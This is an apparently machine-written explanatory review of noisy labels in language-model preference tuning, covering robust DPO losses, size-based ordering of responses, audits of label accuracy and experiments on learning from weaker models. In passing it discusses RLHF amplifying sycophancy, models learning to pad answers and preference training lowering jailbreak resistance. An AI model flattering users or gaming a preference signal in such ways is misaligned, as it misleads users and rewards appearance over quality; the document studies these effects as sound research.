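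This has a drawback for large models. The average over flips is correct for a model that doesn't depend on which labels flipped, but a model that has memorised its training pairs does. The corrected loss has no lower limit because it keeps falling as the margin grows and the weight on a pair never drops below one third. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately could therefore push every margin towards infinity, including those of the wrongly labelled pairs. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their proofs by assuming that the model's outputs are bounded.

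Label smoothing, an older remedy, adds a share of the reversed loss, whereas the correction subtracts one. Smoothing guards against overconfidence, but it further weakens a preference signal that label noise has already weakened. In the example with a true preference of 0.80 and an observed one of 0.68, the smoothed optimum is 0.608.

The flip rate also has to be roughly right. If a developer assumes 30% when the true rate is 20%, the corrected optimum in the same example is 0.95. If the developer assumes 40%, there is no finite optimum at all. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune the rate by cross-validation in practice. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, object that a precise estimate is out of reach for real data, and propose

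$$-\log\frac{\exp(m)+a}{\exp(m)+1},\qquad a=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Up to a constant, this loss is the negative logarithm of $q$ with the model's preference probability in place of $p$. It can't fall without limit, and its gradient shrinks on pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model. Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the noise rate does no harm, but they assume every true preference is certain. If the true preference is 0.80 and the noise rate is 20%, assuming a rate of 30% also moves the optimum of their loss to 0.95.

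### Ordering accuracy from the quality of the sources

A simple model of quality shows where the flip rate might come from when a rule compares two sources, such as a larger and a smaller model. Suppose the better source's mean quality is higher by $D$, the quality of each source's responses is normally distributed across prompts with standard deviation $s$, and the qualities of the two responses to a prompt have correlation $r$. The correlation is positive when both sources do well on the same easy prompts and badly on the same hard ones.

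The difference in quality between the two responses then also follows a bell curve, with mean $D$ and variance $s^2+s^2-2rs^2=2s^2(1-r)$. The rule is right whenever this difference is positive, so

$$\text{ordering accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{s\sqrt{2(1-r)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Thurstone proposed a comparison model of this kind in 1927, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that their correction extends to it.

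If the better source has a mean advantage of half a standard deviation ($D=0.5$, $s=1$), the accuracy with uncorrelated responses is $\Phi(0.354)$, or 64%. It rises to $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%, at a correlation of 0.5, and to 87% at 0.9. With uncorrelated responses, reaching 80% would require a lead of about 1.2 standard deviations. Correlation plays the same role here as overlapping successes did for two models answering pass-or-fail questions. This is a reason to draw both responses from closely related sources, provided the better source keeps its lead in mean quality.

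The same assumptions determine which pairs go wrong. If the two responses differ in quality by an amount $g$, in whichever direction, the label is wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(gD/(s^2(1-r))\big)}.$$

With uncorrelated responses, the error rate is 38% for a difference of 1 and 18% for a difference of 3. At a correlation of 0.5, these rates fall to 27% and 5%. Errors are therefore more common among close pairs, but the error rate stays below half whenever the responses truly differ in quality. Im and Li also analyse labels that become less reliable as the gap narrows, and their guarantee still holds with negligible changes.

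All of this is illustrative. The quality of a maths answer is closer to binary than to normally distributed, and finding $D$, $s$ or $r$ for two sources requires scoring their responses, which would also let us measure the accuracy directly. The formula also counts every pair, including pairs too close for anyone to tell apart, so its percentages aren't comparable with accuracy on separable pairs.

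### Two weak teachers and a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove, in a simple setting, that a correct ordering of two sources can help a model that is already better than both. Inputs $x$ are random points in $d$ dimensions, and the true label of a point depends on which side of a plane through the origin it lies. A model is a direction $\theta$ that defines its own plane. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and the true direction $\theta^*$, so its strength can be expressed by the cosine $\alpha$ of that angle. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees and a cosine of 0.81.

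A stronger teacher, $\theta_c$, and a weaker one, $\theta_r$, label every input, and the student trains to prefer the stronger teacher's label. Where the teachers agree, the two terms of the loss cancel. Where they disagree, one of them is right, but it isn't always the stronger one. If the teachers have accuracies of 70% and 60% and independent errors, they disagree on 46% of inputs, and the stronger one is right on only 61% of those, which gives a noise rate of 39%.

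Averaged over inputs, the student moves along the difference between the two teachers' directions, each scaled to length one:

$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

Each teacher's direction has a part along the truth, of length $\alpha_c$ or $\alpha_r$, and a part at right angles to it, which is that teacher's error. Subtracting leaves $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$ along the truth. This is positive whenever the preferred teacher is stronger, no matter how weak both are. It also leaves the difference of the two errors. The student improves at first if

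$$\underbrace{(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)}_{\text{useful signal}}\;>\;\underbrace{\alpha_0\,\langle u_0,u_v\rangle}_{\text{spurious part}},$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the student's own cosine, and $u_0$ and $u_v$ are the parts of the student's direction and of $v$ at right angles to the truth. The inner product $\langle u_0,u_v\rangle$ is large and positive only if the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's existing error, so that training makes that error worse.

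In many dimensions such an alignment is unlikely to arise by chance, because two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the useful signal is 0.096. If the teachers' errors are random, the spurious part varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $0.59/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions this standard deviation is twice the useful signal, and nearly a third of teacher pairs would initially make the student worse. In 2,000 dimensions the standard deviation is only 0.013. Geng and colleagues prove that above 2,000 dimensions at least 90% of teacher pairs improve this student, and by this estimate their bound is cautious.

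The theorem shows that the student can improve, but the gain may be small. When all the errors are exactly perpendicular, this student can reach at most 80.2%, and one that starts at 60% can reach 62%. Training past the best point lowers accuracy, because the update never changes direction and the student ends up pointing along $v$, which has an accuracy of 57%, lower than either teacher. The proof therefore needs a stopping point, and choosing one in practice requires a trusted measure of performance.

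More data from the same two teachers would not raise the 80.2%, because extra pairs estimate $v$ more precisely, and $v$ includes the teachers' errors. Averaging over ten pairs of different teachers, all with unrelated errors, would raise it to 81.7% by the same calculation.

Several parts of this don't carry over to language models. Language models learn from overlapping text, so their errors are not random directions, and a student may well share mistakes with the models that supply its training pairs. Having many parameters doesn't protect against shared mistakes. Geng and colleagues also use a loss whose gradient doesn't depend on the student, which leaves out DPO's weighting and the growing influence of wrong labels late in training. Their setup uses yes-or-no labels, which have no counterpart to likelihood displacement.

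Geng and colleagues acknowledge that tuning a language model is more complex than their setup, and in their experiments a few datasets with a positive average gap made the model worse. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure, with two models from the ZeroSearch family, which learn to search with a language model standing in for the search engine. Training a stronger student to prefer the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to the 3-billion-parameter model's did not improve the student. The researchers suspect, but did not test directly, that the two models had trained on tasks of different difficulty, so their answers differed in ways other than quality. In the theorem's terms, $v$ would then consist mostly of the spurious part.

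### Errors that share a direction

*Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) gives the standard model from measurement theory, in which an observed value is the true value plus a random error plus a systematic error. Random errors become harmless with enough observations because they cancel out, but the systematic error remains harmful because it shifts every observation in the same direction.

Suppose a preference-labelling rule favours longer responses, adding 0.5 to the log-odds of the "better" mark for every extra 100 words. Response A is slightly worse than B, with true log-odds of −0.4, but is 100 words longer. The labels then follow log-odds of +0.1, and A is marked better 52.5% of the time. With 100 such comparisons, the standard error of the fitted log-odds is 0.2, so the estimate could easily fall on either side of zero. With 10,000, it is 0.02, which puts the expected estimate five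 standard errors above zero, and more data has only made the wrong ordering look more certain. Robust DPO doesn't help, because it moves every observed preference further from one half, including this one.

Errors within a dataset can also lean in one direction, even if that direction differs between datasets. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) discusses this for human raters who work under the same strain. It offers a hypothesis without measurements, but the statistics apply to any source of labels. Averaging does not remove a persistent shift, even if the raters are independent, and correlated errors reduce the effective number of independent labels. By the usual formula for equally correlated errors, 100,000 labels with an error correlation of 0.01 estimate an average about as precisely as 100 independent labels. A million pairs from two models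 of one family may likewise provide very few independent observations of how quality differs from that family's habits.

Some biases cancel when two responses are compared. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated faulty ratings in the data for a model that combines the scores of several judges. With random noise in 30% of the ratings, the model still explained more than half of the variation in preferences. With systematic distortions in 50%, it explained less than 40%. Because the contamination levels differ, these two figures alone don't show that systematic distortions do more harm than random noise. One of the distortions was a rater who scores everything up to two points too high. That bias would disappear if the same rater compared two responses, but a bias that treats the two responses differently would remain.

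The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several biases in preference data, such as undue weight on a response's opening words, a preference for length, formatting habits, and flattery of the user. It warns that these biases pass easily to the final model, and considers length and formatting easier to detect and reduce than flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared chosen and rejected responses in a sample of 2,500 human-labelled examples and found that such features correlate with the labels. The correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, since a longer answer may also be more complete.

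An ordering that is right in most pairs can still be wrong about average reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that people can, in most comparisons, prefer responses that agree with the user without giving them the higher average reward. This can happen because log-odds have no limit. Suppose that nine of ten agreeing responses each beat a disagreeing one 60% of the time, for log-odds of 0.41, and the tenth wins 1% of the time, for log-odds of −4.60. The average is about −0.09, which favors the disagreeing response. A heuristic that is narrowly right on most pairs and badly wrong on a few can fail in the same way.

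One response is to estimate the flip rate separately for each pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, replace $\eta$ with an estimate based on the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the model and their implicit rewards. Where the estimate exceeds one half, the gradient changes sign and the model trains on the reversed label. Xu, Ye and colleagues prove that this recovers the optimum for clean labels if the estimates are accurate.

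Labels alone can't guarantee that accuracy. If 32% of the labels for some kind of pair favour A, then A may usually be the worse response, with 20% of labels flipped, or usually the better one, with 80% flipped. Xu and colleagues use the model's early predictions to choose between these possibilities, reasoning that networks learn general patterns before they memorise noise. But a preference for longer responses is also a general pattern, so the model will learn it early too. Their features also use only averages and absolute differences, which are the same whichever response is labelled better. The estimate can therefore capture that labels are less reliable when lengths differ, but not that they wrongly favour the longer response.

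Overall accuracy can also hide the problem. Suppose the larger of two models is better by 0.8 standard deviations on 80% of prompts and worse by 0.7 on the other 20%, perhaps because it pads short factual answers. Its mean lead is 0.5, and if responses are uncorrelated, the size rule labels 63% of pairs correctly, compared with 64% if the lead were the same on every prompt. But on the prompts where the larger model is worse, 69% of the labels are wrong, and a model trained on them will learn to pad.

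## How often heuristic orderings agree with trusted labels

Two published audits checked labels from the size rule against a better standard and found 66% to 89% agreement. Part of this spread reflects real differences between tasks, and the rest comes from differences in what the percentages measure.

### Agreement with a GPT-4o judge

Geng and colleagues audited their best-performing dataset, in which Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. They had GPT-4o relabel the pairs using the judging method from Tülu 3, the training recipe whose data they wanted to replace. GPT-4o's labels matched the original ones, which always favoured the larger model, on 80.5% of pairs.

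The prompts cover many kinds of request, so most have no answer key. The researchers read some of the pairs and found that the larger model was sometimes right on maths and code where the smaller one was wrong. It sometimes gave more detail on knowledge questions, and on short-answer questions it sometimes reasoned first where the smaller model only stated a result. An answer key could confirm the labels on maths and code, but whether more detail is better is a matter of taste, so the 80.5% partly reflects GPT-4o's preferences.

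Geng and colleagues compare their figure with an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. This comparison makes the rule look somewhat better than it should, because agreement depends on how much the responses differ in quality, and pairing a model with one half its size creates a difference that ordinary preference data may lack.

GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so 80.5% is not the rule's accuracy. Suppose the rule is right with probability $a$, the judge is right with probability $j$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

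$$A=aj+(1-a)(1-j),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a=\frac{A+j-1}{2j-1}.$$

If $A=0.805$ and the judge is right 90% of the time, then $a=0.705/0.8$, or about 88%. The rule's accuracy is then higher than the raw agreement, because some of the disagreements are the judge's mistakes.

| Assumed accuracy of the judge | Implied accuracy of the size rule |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80.5% |
| 95% | 83.9% |
| 90% | 88.1% |
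| 85% | 93.6% |
| 80.5% | 100% |

The formula gives an impossible answer if the judge is less than 80.5% accurate, because independent errors would then produce more disagreement than Geng and colleagues found. We therefore can't use the 65% as the judge's accuracy here. It may understate the judge's accuracy, since people also disagree with each other, or the judge and the rule may make some of the same mistakes.

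Shared mistakes break the calculation. Let $c$ be the share of pairs on which both the rule and the judge are wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so with a 90% accurate judge

$$0.195=(1-a)+0.1-2c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad a=0.905-2c.$$

If the rule and the judge are never wrong together, the rule's accuracy is 90.5%. If every mistake of the judge is also a mistake of the rule, $c$ is 0.1 and the rule's accuracy is 70.5%. Any accuracy between these two values is consistent with the same agreement rate. The judge's bias toward long answers could produce such an overlap. When the larger model pads its answer, the rule marks that answer as better because of the model's size, and the judge may mark it as better because of its length.

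It's unclear whether this happened much in Geng and colleagues' data. The rejected responses were longer on average, at 777 tokens against 709, which would lead a judge that prefers long responses to disagree with the rule. However, the researchers suspect that small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and a few such outputs could raise the average even if the typical pair showed no such gap. They also found that a model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on the size labels. This suggests that the judge favoured longer responses more than the rule did, so this preference probably caused some of the disagreements too. Checking a few hundred pairs of similar length by hand would help more than any formula.

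An agreement rate also depends on the criterion. Geng and colleagues tested both Qwen models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Averaged over three tests, the larger model resisted 57.6% and the smaller one 71.1%. If the criterion is safety, the size rule would be wrong on most pairs from such prompts where one response is safer than the other, however accurate it is elsewhere.

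### Agreement with answer keys

Checking answers against a reference avoids relying on the judge's preferences, but it leaves many pairs unchecked. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports audits of seven datasets labelled by the size rule. Three use the 7,473 training questions of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems like the one about Mara's pencils. The other four use agentic search, in which models search Wikipedia over several turns to answer questions that require several facts. The audits use exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference.

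The first two columns of figures in the table come from the paper. The others are calculated from these by multiplication and show what the audit established about the whole dataset.

| Larger and smaller model | Task | Separable pairs | Accuracy on separable pairs | Label right, share of all pairs | Label wrong, share of all pairs | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 7B, 3B | Search | 21.3% | 88.2% | 18.8% | 2.5% | 78.7% |
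| Qwen3 4B, 1.7B | Search | 19.2% | 89.0% | 17.1% | 2.1% | 80.8% |
| AceSearcher 7B, 3B | Search | 20.8% | 84.5% | 17.6% | 3.2% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 1B | Search | 17.6% | 89.1% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, 1.5B | Maths | 23.6% | 66.3% | 15.6% | 8.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, 1.7B | Maths | 20.3% | 66.8% | 13.6% | 6.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 1B | Maths | 18.8% | 66.7% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 81.2% |

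The 66.3% figure applies only to the 23.6% of pairs in the DeepSeek dataset whose labels exact match could check. Exact match confirmed the labels of 15.6% of all pairs and contradicted those of 8.0%. In the remaining 76.4%, both answers matched the reference or neither did, so the audit can't show whether the labels are right. Overall accuracy would be 92.0% if all of these unchecked labels were right, and 53.8% if they were no better than chance.

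The separable pairs are also not a random sample from which to estimate the rest. They come from questions hard enough that one model fails and easy enough that the other succeeds. When both models solve a question, the larger one may explain its working better or may just write more, and neither has much to do with how often it alone gets the right number.

The accuracy of the size rule depends on the task. Qwen3 4B beat its smaller relative on 89.0% of separable search pairs but only 66.8% of separable maths pairs, and the two Llama models show almost the same drop. So a developer can't measure the noise rate of a pair of models on one task and reuse it for another. By the earlier formula, the rule's accuracy is one half plus the gap in solve rates divided by twice the separable share. The separable shares are similar for both tasks, but the larger models lead by 14 to 16 percentage points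 on search and only 6 to 8 on maths. All seven pairs also compare models within the same family. Across families, the larger model can be worse. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 on a test of competition maths, while the 8-billion-parameter model that Geng and colleagues trained scored 31.2 before that training.

If the errors on separable pairs were random flips, training with a noise rate of one third would need about nine times as many pairs as training with clean labels, using the factor that the theory of random flips gives for near ties. For the search datasets, the factor is between 1.6 and 2.1. The factor measures how much data is needed to recover an ordering, not how much a model gains from having it, so the higher figure is a weaker reason to distrust the maths labels than it may seem.

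The search figures are probably somewhat too favourable. The researchers dropped pairs in which the larger model's response broke the required format, but kept those in which only the smaller model's response did. This removed only 3 of 8,000 pairs for Search-R1, too few to matter to its accuracy of 88.2%, but 879 for Llama. A badly formatted response would presumably have failed exact match, so on the dropped pairs the rule would have been wrong if the smaller model answered correctly and untestable if it didn't. If the smaller Llama model answered 15% of them correctly, about its usual score on such questions, including them would lower the accuracy from 89% to about 81%. The rule may also be right on some of the remaining pairs because of the smaller model's formatting errors, and training on those pairs would teach format more than search.

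The paper states that when exact match can't separate a pair, both responses are usually incorrect. This is plausible for search, where the models score poorly. But for the DeepSeek maths pairs, it would mean that the larger model solved at most 54% of the questions, yet the paper gives it a score of 83.6 on GSM8K. The benchmark and training questions differ, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The statement may describe only the search data, or exact match may have rejected many correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "43 pencils" for "43". The second possibility would matter more, because the 66% would then partly reflect how each model writes its final line.

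### How many pairs to check

A developer with a new dataset will usually check a sample. Suppose that 200 separable pairs, drawn at random, include 160 with the right label. The estimate is 80%, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{200}}=0.028.$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, so the result is 80% plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. Because only about a fifth of pairs were separable in the audits above, finding 200 could mean checking 1,000 pairs against the answer key. This is quick with an automatic check but slow if a person has to read each pair.

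A margin of error of 5.5 points is enough to distinguish a useful rule from random guessing, but it is less adequate for setting the noise rate in a corrected loss. The noise rate could be anywhere from 14.5% to 25.5%, which corresponds to needing 2.0 to 4.2 times as much data. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, and a margin of 2 points takes about 1,500 pairs.

If the size-rule paper's audit covered every pair, its DeepSeek figure is based on about 1,760 separable pairs and has a margin of error of about 2.2 points. In that case, the difference between maths and search is far too large to be chance, but the differences among the three maths datasets could be.

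A larger sample makes the average agreement more precise, but the average can be high even if the rule is usually wrong on one group of prompts. In the earlier example of a larger model that pads short factual answers, the labels were wrong 69% of the time on a fifth of prompts. A sample of 200 pairs would contain about 40 from that group, and perhaps 12 of those would have the right label. Even with so few pairs, the estimated agreement is 30% plus or minus 14 points, clearly below one half. The developer would see this only by splitting the sample by type of prompt, so it seems better to use a limited labeling budget to cover several kinds of prompt than to make the overall figure more precise.

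### Audits of published preference datasets

Even labels from GPT-4 and human raters don't agree perfectly with an independent check, so a heuristic shouldn't be expected to either. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five open preference datasets, labelled mostly by GPT-4 or humans, with FsfairX, a reward model that had no part in the labelling. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs. It disagreed with fewer labels in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to recognise.

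So the reward model contradicts 20–30% of the labels. Those labels aren't necessarily wrong, because the reward model makes errors too, and the same correction for an imperfect judge applies. Some of the disagreement comes from close pairs. Most score differences in HelpSteer are near zero, where either order may be defensible. Another reward model gave similar results, which rules out a quirk of FsfairX but not biases that reward models share. The measured agreement could also be too high if FsfairX was trained on some of the data it was used to check.

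The size rule agreed with GPT-4o 80.5% of the time, about as often as carefully labelled datasets agree with a reward model. This suggests that a disagreement rate of 20% is ordinary in preference data. It doesn't show that the rule labels as well as GPT-4 does, because the pairs differ.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a smaller dataset from all five sources. They kept a pair only if its prompt was well written and not trivially easy, the reward model preferred the chosen response, and that response met a minimum score. After they removed duplicates, 170,000 pairs remained. They added 17,000 maths and coding pairs where the reward model agreed with the label, then 3,000 pairs with information-seeking and reasoning prompts of slightly lower quality. The resulting dataset, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets.

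The scores below are averages over 14 benchmarks for two models that the researchers trained with DPO.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With maths and coding pairs added | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| Full UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

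The full mixture also beat TuluDPO on six other models. Removing pairs with a suspect order doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement. The first 170,000 pairs had already passed that filter, but they improved on TuluDPO by only 0.2 points for Llama and did worse than TuluDPO on two of the smaller models. The final 3,000 pairs, less than 2% of the data, added 0.7 points for Llama, which suggests that the mix of tasks mattered or that the gain was ordinary variation between training runs. Djuhera and colleagues report that no single filter was sufficient. Their result supports careful curation in general, but it doesn't show how much the wrong labels had hurt performance.

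Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a very different number for the same data in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, on five datasets and report the share of samples it flagged.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
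| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that was not trained on that sample, and flags confident contradictions. It flagged 6.09% of the labels for UltraFeedback, while the reward model contradicted the order of at least 20% of the pairs. Both results can be correct because the 6.09% is a rate for single responses, not preference pairs. Pan and colleagues train reward models on single responses, and they label each UltraFeedback response by whether it scored above the median. Suppose the median is 7 and GPT-4 gave two responses 9 and 8 when the second was really better. The pair is in the wrong order, but both responses are correctly labeled "above the median", so neither should be flagged. Conversely, a response with a score just on the wrong side of the median may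 be flagged even though it is better than its partner.

The highest figures need even more careful interpretation. The labels in HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses people preferred. A response that beat a terrible one may be worse than a response that lost to an excellent one. If preferred responses are labeled good and the others bad, the labels will therefore look inconsistent when a classifier evaluates each response separately, and many correct comparisons would be flagged. People probably do disagree more about these pairs than about safety ratings, but a rate of 48% is weak evidence of how many comparisons are mislabeled.

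Cleanlab can also miss a consistent bias in heuristic labels, because its classifier learns from the same kind of labels that it checks. If those labels consistently favor long answers, the classifier will learn that bias and flag the exceptions, so the labels can be strongly biased even when few are flagged. The early predictions that Xu and colleagues rely on have the same problem.

### Using a known gap to find careless judges

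An ordering that holds on average can also help check how carefully people label. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. These users know what they wanted, but nobody controls how carefully they choose. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes taking the two responses from different models, A and B, where A is known to be better on average. A user who reads the responses should pick A more often than B, while one who clicks at random will pick each about half the time.

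Let $\mu$ be the share of comparisons in which careful judges prefer A, and let $t$ be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. The probability that the user picks A is

$$\tfrac12+t\,\big(\mu-\tfrac12\big).$$

This is the same formula as for random flips, with attentiveness in place of $1-2\eta$. A user with an attentiveness of 0.2 produces labels as noisy as a careful user's labels with 40% flipped at random. Cai and Li estimate each user's attentiveness from their choices alone, without the prompts or responses. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and updating its estimate of the distribution across users. They then train only on labels from users whose estimated attentiveness is above a threshold.

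The method needs a wide quality gap between the models. If $\mu$ is 0.8, a careful user picks A about 80 times in 100 and a careless one about 50 times, with a standard error of 4 or 5, so the two are easy to tell apart. If $\mu$ is 0.55, the expected counts are 55 and 50, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size. Separating the two kinds of user by four standard errors takes roughly $\big(2/(\mu-\tfrac12)\big)^2$ comparisons per user, which is about 44 when $\mu$ is 0.8, 400 when it is 0.6 and 1,600 when it is 0.55. When $\mu$ is exactly one half, both kinds of user pick A half the time, and no amount of data can separate them. This is a problem because a company would often like users to compare two recent versions of one model, and these may be close in quality.

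The size of the gap also can't be determined from a user's choices alone. If a user picks A 60% of the time, the choices fit a fully attentive user with $\mu=0.6$ and a nearly careless one, with an attentiveness of 0.2 and $\mu=1$, equally well. Cai and Li therefore assume in their analysis that $\mu$ is known and the same for all users, and they suggest that experts could estimate it from a few tens of comparisons. That seems optimistic for small gaps. With 40 expert labels and a true value of 0.6, the 95% margin is about 15 percentage points, so the estimate could easily be 0.75, which would make a perfectly careful user appear to have an attentiveness of 0.4. The estimate could also fall below one half, which would reverse the assumed order of the models.

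The assumption that all users share one $\mu$ can also fail. Someone who mostly asks questions on which A has no advantage will look careless however closely they read. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account in this case. A harder case is a user who reads everything and prefers B's shorter answers. If they picked A 40% of the time, their estimated attentiveness would be zero, the lowest value the model allows, and the filter would discard their labels. The remaining users tend to agree that A is better, so their labels are least likely to reveal the prompts on which A is not better.

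## Experiments with pairs of stronger and weaker models

An audit can measure how often the size rule labels pairs correctly, but not whether training on those pairs improves a model. Geng and colleagues ran the main training experiments on this question. Their *delta learning hypothesis* is that preference tuning can teach a model to give better responses than either one in its training pairs, because the model learns from the difference between the two (the delta) instead of copying the better one. Four papers from 2026 test parts of this idea, and their results don't all agree.

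### Counting headings

The simplest experiment replaces quality with the number of bold section headings in a response, which a script can count. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. Geng and colleagues prepared responses with fixed numbers of headings and trained copies of the model on them, using either SFT on single responses or DPO on pairs.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
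|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings reduced the number of headings it wrote towards three. Training it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two raised the number to 81, even though both responses had fewer headings than the model already wrote. DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, so DPO alone didn't cause the increase.

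The result supports the hypothesis, but the trained model produced 81 headings by turning nearly every word into one, which is far more than any reader would want. In the training pairs, three headings were better than two, but no pair included an answer with too many. Training can exaggerate any difference that runs the same way in every pair, whether or not the developer wants it. Here the researchers meant to teach only a difference in headings, but the answers of two real models also differ in length, layout and tone.

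### Learning from answers no better than the student's own

To test general quality, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on preference pairs built from 50,000 prompts. The chosen responses were the model's own, and the rejected ones came from Llama 3.2 3B, so no chosen response was better than what the 8B model could already write.

The model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the order lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain is small, and the score on one test of general reasoning fell by 1.3 points. The 1.1-point difference between the two orders is better evidence because those runs differed only in the labels.

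A related experiment used UltraFeedback without the responses from models that ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. DPO on the remaining pairs raised the 3B model's average from 57.8 to 59.0 and the 8B model's from 63.9 to 64.5. SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered the original averages to 54.0 and 56.1. The DPO results show that a model can learn from weaker models' responses, but they don't test the size rule because UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4.

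### The size rule in a full training recipe

Tülu 3's preference data includes responses from models with around 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored the responses. For a larger test, Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took both responses in each pair from small models and labelled the larger model's response as chosen. Each dataset had 264,806 pairs. When a 3B model wrote the chosen responses, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation. GPT-4o rated those responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the Tülu 3 data.

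In the table, MATH tests competition maths. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge the answers, with a correction for length. Jailbreak resistance is an average over three tests and doesn't count towards the 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 31.2 | 12.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 89.2 |
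| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 24.9 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 42.6 | 32.8 | 79.1 |

The best of the cheap datasets did as well as the expensive one. Its 0.4-point lead came almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2, and on the other ten benchmarks both datasets raised the average by about 4.3 points. The recipe also raised the average of OLMo-2-7B-SFT, another open model, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's own preference data. Replacing DPO with SimPO, a similar method that needs no reference model, gave Tülu an average of 62.4.

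Relabelling the best dataset with GPT-4o changed about a fifth of the labels but didn't raise the average, which was 62.9 afterwards. This suggests that the size labels are as useful as GPT-4o's for these responses. It doesn't show that wrong labels are harmless, because relabelling may have introduced about as many errors as it removed.

Each dataset lowered jailbreak resistance, and the one with the best results on other measures lowered it most. Geng and colleagues suspect that preferring Qwen 2.5 3B's responses to the 1.5B model's lowered resistance because the 3B model is easier to jailbreak. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B version (80.5 against 74.4), yet training on that pair also lowered the student's resistance, by 8 points. The researchers also blame the prompts shared by all these datasets, which may not bring out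 differences in safety. If so, knowing which model is safer helps only when the prompts bring out those differences.

### How wide the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues varied the quality gap by pairing each of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with every smaller one. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each of the 21 resulting datasets. To measure the gap, they had GPT-4o rate 10,000 responses from each Qwen model on a scale of 1 to 5, then took the difference between the two models' average ratings.

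Benchmark scores rose with the gap up to about 0.55 and then levelled off. The gap is larger than 0.55 both in the pairs that prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over the 1.5B model's and in the Tülu 3 data, which may be why the two gave such similar results.

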